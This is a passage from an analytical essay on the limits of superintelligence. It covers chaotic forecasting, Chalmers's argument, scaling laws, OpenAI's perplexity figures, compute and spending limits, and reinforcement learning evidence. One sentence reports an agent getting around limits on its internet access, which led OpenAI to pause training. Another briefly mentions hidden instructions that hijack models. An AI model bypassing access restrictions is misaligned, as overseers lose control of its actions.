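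The speed of light is a tighter constraint, at least on very large minds. Yudkowsky placed a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, at the right-hand end of his scale. Light takes almost half a second to cross Jupiter, while a fast nerve signal crosses a human brain in a couple of thousandths of a second. Such a machine could think a great deal in total, but it would have trouble thinking quickly as one mind and might work more like a civilisation. Physical experiments and construction also take time that more thinking cannot eliminate.

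### How far ahead anyone can see

Prediction has the clearest limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial measurement is off by δ₀, the error after time t is about

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(t/τ)

where τ is the Lyapunov time, the time in which an error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some tolerable maximum Δ, which happens at

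T = τ × ln(Δ/δ₀)

If the measurement becomes a thousand times better, δ₀ falls by a factor of 1,000 and T rises by τ × ln(1,000), or about 6.9τ. This adds about seven Lyapunov times of foresight, and another thousandfold improvement adds only seven more. Intelligence cannot overcome this limit, because the missing information is about the world.

How far seven Lyapunov times extend a forecast depends on the system. For the orbits of the inner planets, τ is around five million years, so the gain is about 35 million years. For large weather systems, τ is roughly two days, so the gain is about two weeks. In practice it would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual storms grow faster and spread to the large ones. A superintelligence would probably be little better than we are at forecasting the weather on a given day next month.

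This limits a superintelligence's advantage in one kind of task, but it isn't evidence that people are near the highest possible level in others. Even in chaotic systems, some averages are easy to predict. Nobody knows what the weather in Paris will be on a particular day next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer than January.

Control is often easier than prediction, too. An error grows about 1,100-fold over seven Lyapunov times if nobody intervenes, but only 11% between corrections if a controller measures and corrects the system every tenth of a Lyapunov time. A machine that reacts quickly could therefore steer a system whose distant future it can't predict, as long as it has good sensors and a way to act on the system. Engineers can build both for a fusion reactor, but nobody has a way to steer the weather.

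## Scaling compute, data and models

If minds better than ours are possible, a method that produces human-level AI might also produce something more intelligent with more of the same ingredients. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out this argument in numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which step fails.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers separates three levels of AI. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as the average person. Above it comes AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. A superintelligence must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is then:

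1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI above every human.
3. If there is AI above every human, there will soon be superintelligence.

"Soon" means within decades, but Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or AI systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

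Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. He concedes that every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it better than even odds before 2100.

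Premise 2 depends on extendible methods, which people can easily improve. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, then by definition people can extend that method to get AI above human level. The only open question is whether human-level AI will come from such a method. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because past a certain point improving an emulation only makes it more faithful to the brain. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. If a non-extendible method reached human level first, Chalmers thinks it would probably help people find an extendible one.

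The argument is weakest in its use of the word "easily", because a method can be extendible over one stretch but not the next, and nobody can tell from the early stretch alone. Chalmers considered the possibility that our ability to create intelligence runs out exactly at the human level, and found little reason to expect such a coincidence. There may be a reason to expect it for systems that learn from human writing, which the next section discusses.

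Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent successor. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks the argument is likeliest to fail because people or AI systems choose not to continue. Premise 3 is mostly about AI systems that design other AI systems, whereas scaling is a more ordinary route in which human engineers keep extending the method themselves.

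Scaling looks like a good candidate for an extendible method because developers know what to add and can predict at least one effect of adding it. But the effect they can predict might not be the one that matters, or they might run out of compute or data to add.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 DeepMind study usually called Chinchilla, after the language model it introduced. DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

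L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because some things in text, such as the name a novelist picks for a new character, can't be predicted with certainty. The other two terms are the error added by having too small a model and too little data.

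Multiplying the parameters by ten divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, so a little over half of that term disappears. Nothing else in the formula changes. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, which gives the following:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Relative compute | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
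| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| Ten times the parameters and data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher was four times Chinchilla's size and used nearly as much training compute, but it did worse because it was trained on too little text. Using a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would reduce the loss by only 6%, though it would halve the part that scaling can remove. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, later found that the published constants fitted the study's data poorly. In Epoch's correction, the exponent for model size barely changes but the data term changes a lot, so the figures in the table are rough.

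The same fall in loss could improve a model's abilities a little or a lot, depending on which tokens the model gets better at predicting. The loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, but whether the proof works may depend on a handful of them. Getting better at predicting those few may improve the model's proofs far more than getting better at the rest.

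Small changes can also have large effects when a task requires many correct steps, as in the twenty-step project described earlier. On a test that gives credit only if all 100 tokens of an answer are right, increasing accuracy per token from 97% to 99% raises the pass rate from about 5% to 37%. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some apparently sudden jumps in ability may come from this kind of scoring. In other cases, simple scaling laws have broken down. Developers can therefore forecast a larger model's loss much better than its abilities.

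### Effective compute and the capability index

How quickly the ingredients grow is easier to measure. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors. Besides the 1.5-fold growth in computation per dollar already mentioned, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year, meaning that developers need a third as much computation to reach the same performance as the year before. The product is

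1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to tenfold. The largest uncertainty is in the algorithms. Another estimate that they cite puts efficiency gains for modern models at sixfold a year, which would double the total to about 22-fold.

The factor of three matters for the methods question because it comes from better algorithms rather than more compute, more data or larger models. Without it, growth would be 3.75-fold a year, or about 550,000-fold over a decade instead of ten-billion-fold. But Genewein and colleagues report that most of the efficiency gains came from many small changes and few from breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind current language models, so it seems fair to count most of the gains as tuning of a known method.

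Epoch's Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how much this growth has improved AI models. Different models are tested on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy, so Epoch statistically estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, somewhat as Elo ratings do for chess players. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 it has risen by around 15 points a year, almost twice as fast as before.

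On these figures, a tenfold increase in effective compute has come with a gain of about 15 points. The next 15 points would take another tenfold increase, so steady progress on the index needs exponentially growing inputs. Three more years at the same rate would add 45 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody knows whether a system with that score would be a superintelligence. The index has no threshold for superintelligence, and a one-point gain does not always mean the same increase in usefulness.

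There is no sign of a stall since September. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a separate index with a different scale, on which the leading model scored 58 in late September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 in November for the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Companies had mostly kept their pretraining losses secret. That changed with OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in the Chinchilla formula, but OpenAI measures it on its own internal code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. If the logarithm is the natural one, the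 figures convert into the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token:

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

For more than a year, OpenAI's researchers had been giving their models unsolved mathematical problems. Pachocki writes that the important results started once they switched to the model at 0.76, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. The timing is good evidence that pretraining still matters, but weaker evidence that the drop in perplexity caused these results, because, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, everything else about the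 models was improving over the same period.

Mowshowitz also notices that OpenAI's plot shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. This is more awkward for a simple account of scaling. Epoch's index rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released during that period. Most of that gain must have come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other work done after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that writing out a long chain of reasoning greatly improves what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity.

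The flat stretch occurred partly because OpenAI went a long time without fully retraining a base model (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*). Perplexity then fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term investments in research and compute and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI systems have made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

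The plot has other weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort the comparison, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its own base model, MAI-2, using OpenAI's test data and the same tokens. So models from different companies can be compared, at least when one company shares its test data with another.

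Nobody knows the lowest achievable value either, and how impressive the progress looks depends on it. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the error that any model could remove if the lowest value is 0.3, and almost half if it is 0.6.

### What could stop the growth

Data is the limit that has attracted the most attention. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. According to the Chinchilla formula, buying more chips would then do very little for pretraining. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla itself, because adding parameters doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

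Developers can try to generate training data. Models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stopped improving and sometimes got worse. Results are better when a model spends extra computation on its answers and the next model trains only on those that a checker judges good. Simulations and interactions with users can also supply more data as compute grows.

Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that the real shortage has always been of ways to check text, rather than of text itself. A model can write unlimited text, but something outside the model has to establish which of it is true. Mathematical proofs and computer code are easy to check, while business plans and medical advice are not. This useful correction suggests that the data limit will affect different subjects at different times. Ding and Wang recommend commercial supply chains as a source of checkable facts,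 such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. They work for Alibaba, which runs such markets, and they propose experiments that could prove them wrong but report no results from them. For now, the fall in OpenAI's perplexity suggests that a shortage of data has not stopped pretraining from improving, at least for code.

The supply of chips limited scaling in 2025. Many people concluded that scaling was over when GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes the drop largely to limited computing capacity. OpenAI had an estimated 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. A pretraining run that kept up the growth of earlier GPT models, at about 10^27 arithmetic operations, would probably have occupied around half of them for three months, while customers and experiments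 also needed them. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to use compute to improve performance. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which Epoch's Josh You called unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing about fivefold a year. OpenAI's return to pretraining in 2026 is consistent with a pause in scaling.

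Chips that train a model together have to exchange data. As models grow, moving data between memory, chips and buildings can take longer than the calculations, so each extra chip contributes less.

Power is becoming a constraint on where developers can build data centers. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September. If power use grew as fast as spending, at 2.5-fold a year, the largest site would need around 90 gigawatts in five years, nearly a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. This is not a fixed limit, because developers can spread a training run over several sites and buy more efficient chips, but utilities would still have to supply most of that power.

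Judging by the arithmetic, money is the most certain limit on scaling. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of it is for AI. If it grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, it would reach $71 trillion, more than half of the world's current annual output. Even at 77% a year, it would reach about $12.6 trillion. Spending growth therefore has to slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy grow far faster. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3), and a thousandfold increase would take a little over four and a half years instead of three. Investors could also lose patience sooner. thezvi mentions a market fall in November 2026 large enough for President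 Trump to intervene.

The factor of three from better algorithms isn't guaranteed either. Genewein and colleagues cite a study which found that sustaining Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, each new efficiency gain will take more research effort than the last. AI systems that do research might supply the extra effort, in which case recursive self-improvement would partly replace scaling.

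Chalmers thought deliberate slowing was the most likely defeater, and in 2026 companies began to slow down on a small scale. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By late November it had still released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

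Pachocki's post proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. International Business Times reports that the proposal doesn't specify what milestone would lift a limit or who would check it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also called for companies to pace their progress. But according to Anthropic's stock market filing, quoted by thezvi, this call doesn't describe the company's own development or release schedule. Competition between companies and countries makes any pause hard to maintain. A pause would delay scaling without showing that scaling had stopped working.

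### The dispute over a new method

Many AI researchers expect scaling to fall short even if nothing interrupts it. In a survey of 475 researchers for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, scaling is unlikely to produce superintelligence either. However, respondents could have read "current approaches" as pretraining alone or as everything that companies were doing, and they answered before the steep improvements of 2026.

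Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes what some sceptics want to build instead. LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, says that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. He thinks a system should learn to predict what will happen in an abstract description of the world that leaves out unimportant details. For example, it should predict that a falling glass will break, but not the exact shape of every splinter. A second system would act, observe the consequences and use the predictions to plan. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2, one version of this design, moved objects it had never seen before on command. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that research drove progress from 2012 to 2020 and scaling drove it from 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field needs new ideas again now that the computers are so large.

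The sceptics' best evidence is that machines need far more experience than people do. A learner driver in Florida can qualify for the test after 50 supervised hours, or perhaps 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. This comparison overstates the gap, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see and move. Language models can also learn new tasks from a few examples in their instructions, although without some added memory they lose what they learned when the conversation ends.

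A subtler problem is that a model trained to copy records of other people's actions may treat its own actions as evidence. For example, a model might be trained on doctors' notes that list treatments but leave out test results. The doctors gave a certain drug only after a positive test, so the notes show the drug followed by signs of the disease. When the model prescribes the drug itself, it may conclude that the patient has the disease. More notes of the same kind won't correct this, because they also leave out the test results. The model has to act and see what happens. Genewein and colleagues list this among the problems that might require major changes, along with confident false statements and instructions hidden in a document that hijack a model.

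Proponents of scaling reply that developers have dealt with problems like these by adding to the method. Language models began as pure text predictors. Developers then trained them to follow instructions, gave them search engines and other tools, rewarded them for correct answers, and let them reason at length. Genewein and colleagues say that all the problems on their list have become somewhat less severe in newer models. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The flat stretch in OpenAI's perplexity partly supports both sides. As the sceptics would expect, most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025 did not come from better text prediction. But developers made that progress by adding to the same kind of model rather than replacing it.

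A theoretical argument also suggests that the method could achieve a great deal. Genewein and colleagues observe that AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, combines a very general predictor with planning. Pretraining builds an increasingly general predictor, and test-time compute and reinforcement learning add something like planning. They rightly call this argument incomplete, because a proof about unlimited computation doesn't establish how much computation a real system would need.

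### More scaling, or a new method

Part of the dispute is about where an existing method ends and a new one begins. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was new for language models in 2024 and is now routine. Because the methods question is about today's methods, it helps to set a cutoff date, such as the end of 2026, and count everything in regular use by then as one of today's methods.

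A later change then counts as more scaling if the 2026 recipe could have reached the same ability with more compute and data. It counts as a new method if the old recipe would have levelled off below that ability whatever anyone spent. By this test the likely candidates fall out roughly as follows:

| Change to a system of late 2026 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters, data or chips | Scaling | Same recipe, larger inputs |
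| Longer reinforcement learning or longer reasoning | Scaling | Developers already do both |
| Cheaper training, for example by using only part of the network for each token | Scaling of effective compute | Same ability at lower cost |
| Parameters that keep changing after release | Depends on the evidence | A very large working memory might do the same job |
| Predicting abstract states instead of text, as LeCun proposes | Probably a new method | Changes what the system learns to do |
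| Learning entirely by trial and error, with no human data | Probably a new method | Removes pretraining |

Researchers can partly check such verdicts without building a superintelligence. They can train small, medium and large systems with both the old recipe and the new one, then plot ability against compute. If the new recipe reaches every level of ability with, for example, a fifth of the compute, it is an efficiency gain, and a company with five times the budget could have matched it using the old recipe. If the old curve flattens while the new one keeps rising, the new recipe adds something that scaling the old one did not. Curves measured on small systems may bend at larger scales, so results from the largest systems could still overturn the conclusion.

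## Whether systems trained on human work can surpass it

Human ability is a more plausible limit for language models than for most other machines, because they learn from human writing. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a person would write next, including mistakes. A perfect predictor would write just like a person, so one might expect more compute and data to bring models up to human ability but no further.

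*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this objection. Suppose three experts score 50%, 60% and 70% on a test, and a model learns exactly how often they give each answer. If it answers with the same frequencies, it scores 60%, the average of the three, and an average can never exceed the best expert's score. But the proof covers only a model that reproduces human answers in their original proportions, and developers can use what a model has learned in several other ways.

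### Averaging out individual errors

Suppose eleven advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 advisers, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if all the advisers learned from the same bad textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, no matter how many there are. And on questions where each adviser is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven will be right only about 25% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

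Lowering a setting called temperature can have the effect of this kind of vote within a single language model. If 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and the rest split evenly among six blunders, a model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability and rescales the results, raising the best move to 73%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the best move, even though most of the players it learned from did not.

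Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three small language models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the text of game records from the chess website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and the other two on games by players rated up to 1300 and up to 1500. The models were not given the rules or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish, and it lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

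With the temperature near zero, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 points in 100 games against one rated 1000, so the model limited to 1000 improved on its teachers by a large margin. The model limited to 1500 did not improve on its teachers.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's training games were not varied enough. Stronger players' games showed less variety in common positions. A player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, and a vote among such players removes the slips. Players rated 1500 differ from those rated 2000 in more than carelessness, because they also share gaps in knowledge that a vote among them cannot fill. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

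### Combining knowledge, and predicting what the writer already knew

People differ in what they know as well as in the errors they make. A heart specialist and a skin specialist might take the same multiple-choice test, half on each subject, with four options per question. If each answers their own half perfectly and guesses the rest, each scores 62.5% on average. In a large set of answers drawn equally from both kinds of specialist, the right option makes up about 62.5% of the answers to every question, and each wrong option about 12.5%. A model trained on those answers scores 100% if it always picks the most common one.

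Zhang and colleagues prove a general form of this result, but it relies on non-specialists guessing at random. If most skin specialists believed the same myth about hearts, the model might repeat it. A large language model can partly avoid this by using context, since an article in a heart journal reads differently from a post on a gossip forum.

Combining findings from two fields can also produce something that nobody knew. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of papers. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers. He suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. A model trained on papers from many fields could suggest thousands of such connections, though someone would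 still have to test them.

Yudkowsky has emphasised that text can be harder to predict than to write, which gives models another way to surpass the people who wrote their training data. Someone who writes "8,051 = 83 × 97" can start with 83 and 97 and multiply them. A model that predicts the text from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to find its factors, which is far harder when the numbers are long. Similarly, a scientist writes up an experiment after seeing the result, while the model has to predict the result from the description of the method. Perfect prediction would therefore take much more ability than the writers had.

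This argument shows that pretraining rewards superhuman ability, but not that models acquire it. If factoring long numbers is too hard for a model, the factors are unpredictable text to it, like the names in a novel. A model can also have an ability without using it. When it predicts a chess beginner's next move, the correct prediction is often a blunder, even if the model could play better.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

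Reinforcement learning rewards results instead of imitation. In the form common for mathematics and programming, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then compares each solution with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

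If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the right solutions and less likely to produce the wrong ones. The calculation uses no human solutions, so it doesn't limit the model to human ability.

The model has to succeed sometimes to learn. If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems just beyond its ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has only a 1.6% chance of producing a correct solution to learn from in 16 attempts.

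### Whether this training adds ability

Since the model can learn only from its own successes, reinforcement learning might only make it better at finding solutions it could already reach after pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

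The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

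A made-up case with two problems shows how both can happen at once:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 5% | 0% |
| Average score, one attempt | 5% | 45% |
| Average score, 128 attempts | 99.9% | 50% |

In this example, training made the model nine times better in ordinary use but left it unable to solve problem B. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities came from their base models. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did let the smaller model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

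One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. On AIME, an American mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a success only when the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

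Guessing probably explains only part of the original result. Wen and colleagues relied on a smaller language model to judge the reasoning, although they checked some of its judgments by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions themselves, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 questions that the base model rarely got right. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

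The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability comes from problems that the base model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in a new programming language. Their base model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because every attempt earned the same reward and so gave the model nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

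This result is hard to explain if training only brings out solutions the model could already find. But a person had to design a helpful system of partial credit. In a separate set of tasks about simulating bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations, but did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a good explanation for the conflicting findings. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning did not increase the share of these familiar problems that a model solved within 128 attempts. But practice on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the model could solve only occasionally,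 also helped it with problems of 15 to 20 steps. The share solved rose by up to 42 percentage points. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested the kinds of problem that pretraining covers heavily.

Pretraining still mattered. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue moved the same arithmetic to an unfamiliar setting, such as from zoo animals to schools, reinforcement learning helped only if the new setting had made up about 1% of the pretraining data; 0.1% was too little.

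Later work is mostly consistent with this. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they showed each model worked solutions to problems near its limit before reinforcement learning, twenty per round, the share rose 9.8 points above that of the base models. This partly supports Yue and colleagues, since the new ideas came from a teacher. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the length of training also matters, because early training tends to narrow a model's range and prolonged training can widen it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what a model can do.

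If training can move that edge a little, developers can try to move it again. Ten rounds that each added four steps would take a model from ten-step problems to fifty-step ones. None of these experiments went nearly that far, and all used models much smaller than the leading ones.

### AlphaZero and learning from experience

Games show how far repeated small improvements can go. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, began with the rules and a neural network with random parameters. It used no human games. Its training repeated this loop:

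1. The network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore hundreds of possible continuations. It spends most of its effort on moves that look promising or turn out well.
3. AlphaZero plays a move that the search favoured, then does the same for the other side until the game ends. The rules determine the winner.
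4. Training adjusts the network so that its first impression of each position moves closer to what the search found, and its prediction of the winner moves closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network plays the next games, so each search starts from better estimates.

Suppose the network gives move A a 50% chance of being best and move B only 10%. The search shows that A loses the queen, so 75% of the search goes to B. Training then raises the network's estimate for B towards 75%. Next time, the network favours B before any search, and the new search can look further ahead.

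AlphaZero always trained against itself, so the games never became too easy or too hard. The rules also determined the result as reliably for superhuman players as for beginners. Training language models on their predecessors' best answers can create a similar loop, but only with a reliable way to tell which answers are best.

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, want to extend this approach beyond games. In a 2025 essay, they argued that human data is reaching its limits and that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. For example, a health assistant could learn from changes in a user's heart rate and sleep rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice.

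This would remove the human limit on feedback, but it would be slow. AlphaZero could play millions of games within hours, while a change of diet may take months to show an effect, and other things in the user's life change during that time. A measurement can also miss what people care about, as when someone lowers their resting heart rate with drugs they don't need.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe another possible ceiling, the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People extracted concepts such as force from experience, over centuries of observation and experiment. Language models receive these concepts ready-made and are very good at recombining them. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because only an agent with experiences can connect physical reality to symbols. If he is right,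 an AI system might think much faster than people and remember far more, but still be limited to human concepts.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual quantity of text, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

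They are probably right about the outcome, but it is weak evidence of a difference between machines and people. No person in 1680 could have reached general relativity either. It took more than two centuries, many scientists, and observations that nobody had yet made, such as a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A fairer test would ask whether the model could take the next step. Before Newton published his theory of gravity, Kepler had found that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. Huygens had worked out the acceleration needed for circular motion, which is

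a = 4π²r / T²

Replacing T² with r³ shows that the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². A system that could only recombine existing ideas might therefore find that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of distance. The idea that the same force pulls an apple and holds the Moon in orbit is a larger conceptual step and a better test of Lerchner's claim. Researchers could try a version of the experiment with text from before 1900, since much more of it survives.

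AlphaZero is a partial counterexample. DeepMind researchers extracted some of its chess concepts and taught them to four grandmasters, who then improved at the related positions. Lerchner could answer that people had already divided the chessboard into squares and pieces, so AlphaZero never had to find concepts in raw sights and sounds. Training on video or on data from robots and scientific instruments might supply that experience, unless his claim about experiencing agents is right.

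Ding and Wang argue that a model that perfectly imitates human writing inherits human concepts, and that it needs evidence from outside language to tell whether a new concept fits the world. This argument seems more plausible than those that rely on consciousness. The need for outside evidence could still limit progress to the pace of physical experiments.

Recent mathematical results are evidence against the simple view that a system trained to imitate human work cannot surpass it. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Choosing the most common answer among earlier human attempts could not have produced these proofs, because none of those attempts was correct. The proofs do not establish whether reinforcement learning added the ability, since a base model might also have found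 some of them with enough attempts.

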